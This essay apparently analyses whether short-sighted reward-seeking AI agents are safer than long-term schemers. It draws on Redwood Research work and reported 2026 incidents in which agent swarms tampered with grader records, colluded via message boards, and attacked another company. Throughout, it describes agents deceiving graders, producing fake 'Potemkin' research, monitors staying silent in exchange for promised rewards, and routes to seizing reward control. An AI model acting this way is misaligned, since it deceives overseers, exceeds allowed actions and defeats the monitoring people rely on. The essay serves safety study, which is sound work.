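Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of the date-sorting agent. If they are schemers with the same goal, they have reason to work together and can wait years for a good moment to act. If they are reward-seekers, each wants only its own ten out of ten. None of them gains from planting a weakness in next year's model, and the developer can give each one the score it wants for free. They also can't wait, so they will make clumsy attempts that people notice. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being caught, the chance of missing all of the first ten is about 1 in 1,000.

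This is the best argument that myopia makes agents safer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* accepts much of it, then describes several ways such agents could still cause a catastrophe.

### Deception within the episode

An agent with short-term goals has no reason to fake good behaviour for years, but deceiving whoever decides its score benefits it before the episode ends. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in the July attack expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. OpenAI reports that the models discussed these attempts openly in their reasoning. The models aimed the attempts almost entirely at the automated grader, not at people, as we would expect if their goals were short-term.

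People are not much safer when an agent's plan doesn't involve them. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, points out that the techniques the agents were developing to fool the grader would also alter records that a human might read. An agent has the same reason to deceive people who stand between it and its goal, as happened with the maintainers in AISI's test.

Redwood expects the main near-term harm to be less dramatic, with agents filling safety research with reports that look thorough but are wrong. It calls this Potemkin work. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that somebody can check, and safety research is harder to check than research that makes AI more capable, where experiments soon show whether an idea works. A developer who believed the reports might give AI systems more control because of them, even though no agent had planned beyond its own report.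 Redwood calls its analysis speculative, but agents that invent results to match a reference answer already produce Potemkin work on a small scale.

### Whether people would notice in time

Developers might be able to expose a reward-seeker by using its indifference to the future, in what Redwood calls an honest test. They put the agent in an isolated container, tell it truthfully that it controls its own training there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should do so even if it knows that the developers will then withdraw it. But the test requires the agent to believe the developers, and it might reasonably suspect that they will interrupt it and train the behaviour away.

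Discarding the models that the test exposes can also raise the share of influence-seekers among those that remain. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 90 are reward-seekers and 10 are influence-seekers, and the test exposes 90% of the reward-seekers but none of the influence-seekers. After the developer discards the exposed models, 9 reward-seekers and 10 influence-seekers remain, so the share of influence-seekers has risen from 10% to more than half.

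Training a single model against the warning signs could have a similar effect, because it favours any motive that keeps the signs from appearing. The agent's goals would then extend beyond one episode to the whole of deployment, giving it a reason to behave well while people are watching. Redwood thinks developers could avoid this if they had time. But if they are competing with others, they may have to choose between deploying a model they know is misaligned, training harder against the signs, and falling behind.

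Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that short-sighted agents are easy to notice. OpenAI's agents set off alerts weeks before the attack. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But noticing was not enough, because the staff on call in June let the run continue. Redwood warned of this kind of failure when it said that fitness-seekers might never do anything incriminating enough to make developers stop and fix the cause.

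### Whether copies would protect one another

Developers can use one copy of a model to monitor another. Suppose the monitor is a reward-seeker that earns 1 for a correct report and 0 for missing something the developers later discover. It gains nothing by covering for the other copy, so it reports the misbehaviour. This fails when the misbehaviour is too subtle for developers to recognise, because the monitor then expects no reward for reporting it.

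It could also fail if the other copy can make a credible promise. An agent that expects to take control of the reward system could offer the monitor a perfect score for its silence. Redwood Research discusses a similar promise between the separate actions of one agent and compares it to Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle about a stranded traveller who promises to pay a driver once they reach town. A purely selfish traveller would have no reason to pay after arriving, so a driver who foresees this leaves him by the road. An agent that has seized control of the reward would have no selfish reason to keep its promise to its helpers either. But it would give up almost nothing by doing so, so even a slight inclination to keep promises would be enough. Redwood therefore doesn't find theoretical obstacles to collusion very reassuring.

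The July attack is strong evidence that copies given separate tasks sometimes help each other. Hundreds of agents shared discoveries without asking for anything in return. There were exceptions, such as an agent that considered withholding a method until it had finished using it, in case the others rushed to use it too or someone fixed the flaw.

The attack provides less evidence about monitors, because no agent had been given the task of reporting. The closest thing to a test came afterwards, when Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, some of which came from copies of itself. It sometimes played down deception. The investigators noticed no case in which it lied, but they warn that they may have missed one.

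### Why some agents gave up their own pass

The agents that risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the grader are hard to classify as either reward-seekers or schemers. A pure reward-seeker would have kept trying to pass in its own run. Schemers with a shared long-term plan would have had little reason to risk or end their runs just to fool one benchmark's grader. They would also have had good reason to hide from people, which these agents rarely tried to do.

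*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a forum post, proposes that OpenAI had trained groups of agents on a shared reward. It cites the company's earlier system for playing the video game Dota 2, which used a number called team spirit, here written w, to mix each player's own reward with the team's average:

reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × team average

Suppose five agents each have a separate task, and one can give up its own chance of passing to raise the chance of each of the other four by ten percentage points. The higher its own chance of passing, the more team spirit it needs for this trade to be worthwhile.

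| The volunteer's own chance of passing | Team spirit above which volunteering pays |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.94 |
| 90% | Never |

An agent trained this way could keep cooperating in an evaluation where agents don't share scores. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to work together and believes the habit generalised, but the shared reward is the post's inference. The post also cites, as support, research that Anthropic published in August, in which its agents cooperated less smoothly.

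A commenter on the post suggests that obedience explains the behavior instead. An agent that has learned to carry out a coordinator's assignments may follow any message that looks like an assignment, much as ants follow a scent trail without working out what the colony needs. If agents weigh the benefit to the group, they should volunteer more readily when the others have more to gain, whereas if they are obeying, volunteering should depend on whether somebody tells them to.

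The record contains evidence for both accounts. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective," and Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments originating with the main coordinator. But some of the first agents to arrange for information about the grader to reach the others did so without being recruited, and at least one described this as altruistic. OpenAI attributes the incident to messages between agents, impossible tasks and the models' persistence. That explanation is compatible with either account.

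In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says that many recruits also had only a small budget left, which made volunteering more rational. In the table, an agent with a 2% chance of passing needs a third as much team spirit to volunteer as one with a 10% chance. This may also explain why an agent that thought its flag was probably correct dropped a risky experiment at the last minute. But an agent with no team spirit gains nothing by volunteering, even when its run is hopeless. Cotra adds that some agents with solvable tasks also helped the others.

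Another forum post, *Liquid intelligence*, argues that identical copies have a strong reason to cooperate because each can expect the other to choose as it does. Nearly all the attackers ran on one model. This could explain why they shared information while they were all still working, but a volunteer whose run was about to end could expect nothing in return. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* interprets the agents as having an inhumanly narrow view in which only satisfying the grader mattered. That describes most of the campaign well, but not the volunteers, whose own scores couldn't benefit.

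The explanation that seems to fit the evidence best is that the agents had a trained habit of cooperating and cared little about losing a run. Pressure from recruiters probably persuaded some reluctant agents. Researchers could separate these causes by giving agents the chance to make the same sacrifice while varying the benefit to others, whether the agents receive an instruction, and their chances of passing. Until someone does this, developers can't assume that short-term goals will stop copies from colluding.

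### Whether a cheap reward would satisfy them

A developer can give a reward-seeker the high score it seeks, but cannot reasonably satisfy a schemer that seeks control of the world's resources. Redwood Research proposes satiation, which means giving an agent most of what it seeks as long as it appears to cooperate. A developer could promise the date-sorting agent full marks whether or not the repair works, provided the agent stays inside its folder. Cheating would then add nothing to its score. If the agent also has some wish to be helpful, it can concentrate on the repair, but otherwise it may do no useful work.

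The July attack suggests that such a deal might fail, because an offer satisfies an agent only if the agent believes it. The agents that had worked out their flags could already have passed, but they did not know this, so they still attacked another company. Redwood advises developers to be truthful about how they score their models, at least in a trusted section of the prompt, and doubts that developers could lie for long without being found out.

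If a small reward is enough to satisfy an agent, a criminal or another AI with larger ambitions could promise it the same reward for helping to undermine its developer. If the agents in July were simply obeying messages, a recruiter might not need to promise anything.

### Seizing control to secure a reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would have an incentive to take over the process that rewards it. Suppose a developer sends a large reward whenever something about the world is satisfactory, and leaves the agent to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfies the developer. No observation can refute this, because the reward was sent every time the developer was satisfied. The agent then has a reason to make the reward arrive regardless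 of the state of the world.

Securing that reward could take unlimited resources, for the same reason that Bostrom's paperclip-maker never stops checking. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that, under two assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, they write that deploying one would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. They consider limiting the agent to short-term goals (myopia) as a remedy but have concerns about it.

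How much a short horizon would help depends on how many actions share a reward. An agent scored after one small repair has no time to seize control. But Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which can cover many separate transcripts. If a developer keeps training a model on the results of its deployment, the model might come to treat months of work by thousands of copies as one episode.

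Smaller tasks would shorten the episode but make coordination harder. MONA could shorten the agent's time horizon further, because it scores each step separately and so favours agents that care about single actions. Taking over in one action is nearly impossible. Redwood suggests that after training such an agent, a developer could drop the step-by-step approval in deployment and give every step the final reward. The agent would then be as useful as an ordinary reward-seeker, though it might still collude with itself across separate actions.

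Even an agent with enough time to take over may have little to gain from it. As in the pass/fail model, if people will give the agent its reward 99% of the time, a slight reluctance to harm them would restrain it even if it were certain to win. If people delivered the reward only 80% of the time, an agent with a 90% chance of success would have a reason to try, and only a reluctance of more than 0.10 would stop it.

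Redwood Research raises a similar worry in an essay. It is also somewhat sceptical that so modest a goal would directly motivate an agent to take over the world, but it argues that people are unpredictable, especially during an upheaval caused by AI, and that a very capable agent might find force more dependable.

### How long fitness-seekers would stay safer

Redwood concludes that fitness-seekers are easier to control than schemers over a wide range of abilities, but that wildly superhuman ones would pose an enormous risk of loss of control. It also doubts that their goals would stay short-term until they reached that level. One copy might acquire an ambitious goal, by chance or because somebody gave it an ambitious task, and spread that goal to others through shared notes. It would have a reason to recruit them, and copies that want only immediate reward have little reason to keep their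 goals from changing. Even a weak long-term motive could lead an agent to undermine future safeguards when doing so barely reduces its current reward.

Cotra is more pessimistic about how close this is. She judged the July attack to be more than halfway in severity between the cheating known six months earlier and a full AI takeover. In August, she expected that within six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring while the company handed over more of its work.

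A commenter on her essay replied that the agents may have been trying very hard to finish their tasks and found communication and concealment useful for that. If so, they would have had little reason to keep a hidden group going after the test. Redwood notes that reward-seeking agents also face another obstacle, since a copy running where nobody monitors or trains it has no reward to seek and so may have no reason to help the agent that launched it. A capable agent might find a way around this.

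But a project can outlast the agents working on it even if none of them plans that far ahead. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra recounts from OpenAI's report that agents running on a different model found the old message board on 19 July and built on the work there, eventually finding a way to load the easier targets the earlier agents had made. Erasing a board may only delay the next group. OpenAI wiped an earlier one on 6 July, and agents were communicating on a new board within about a day of the tests restarting.
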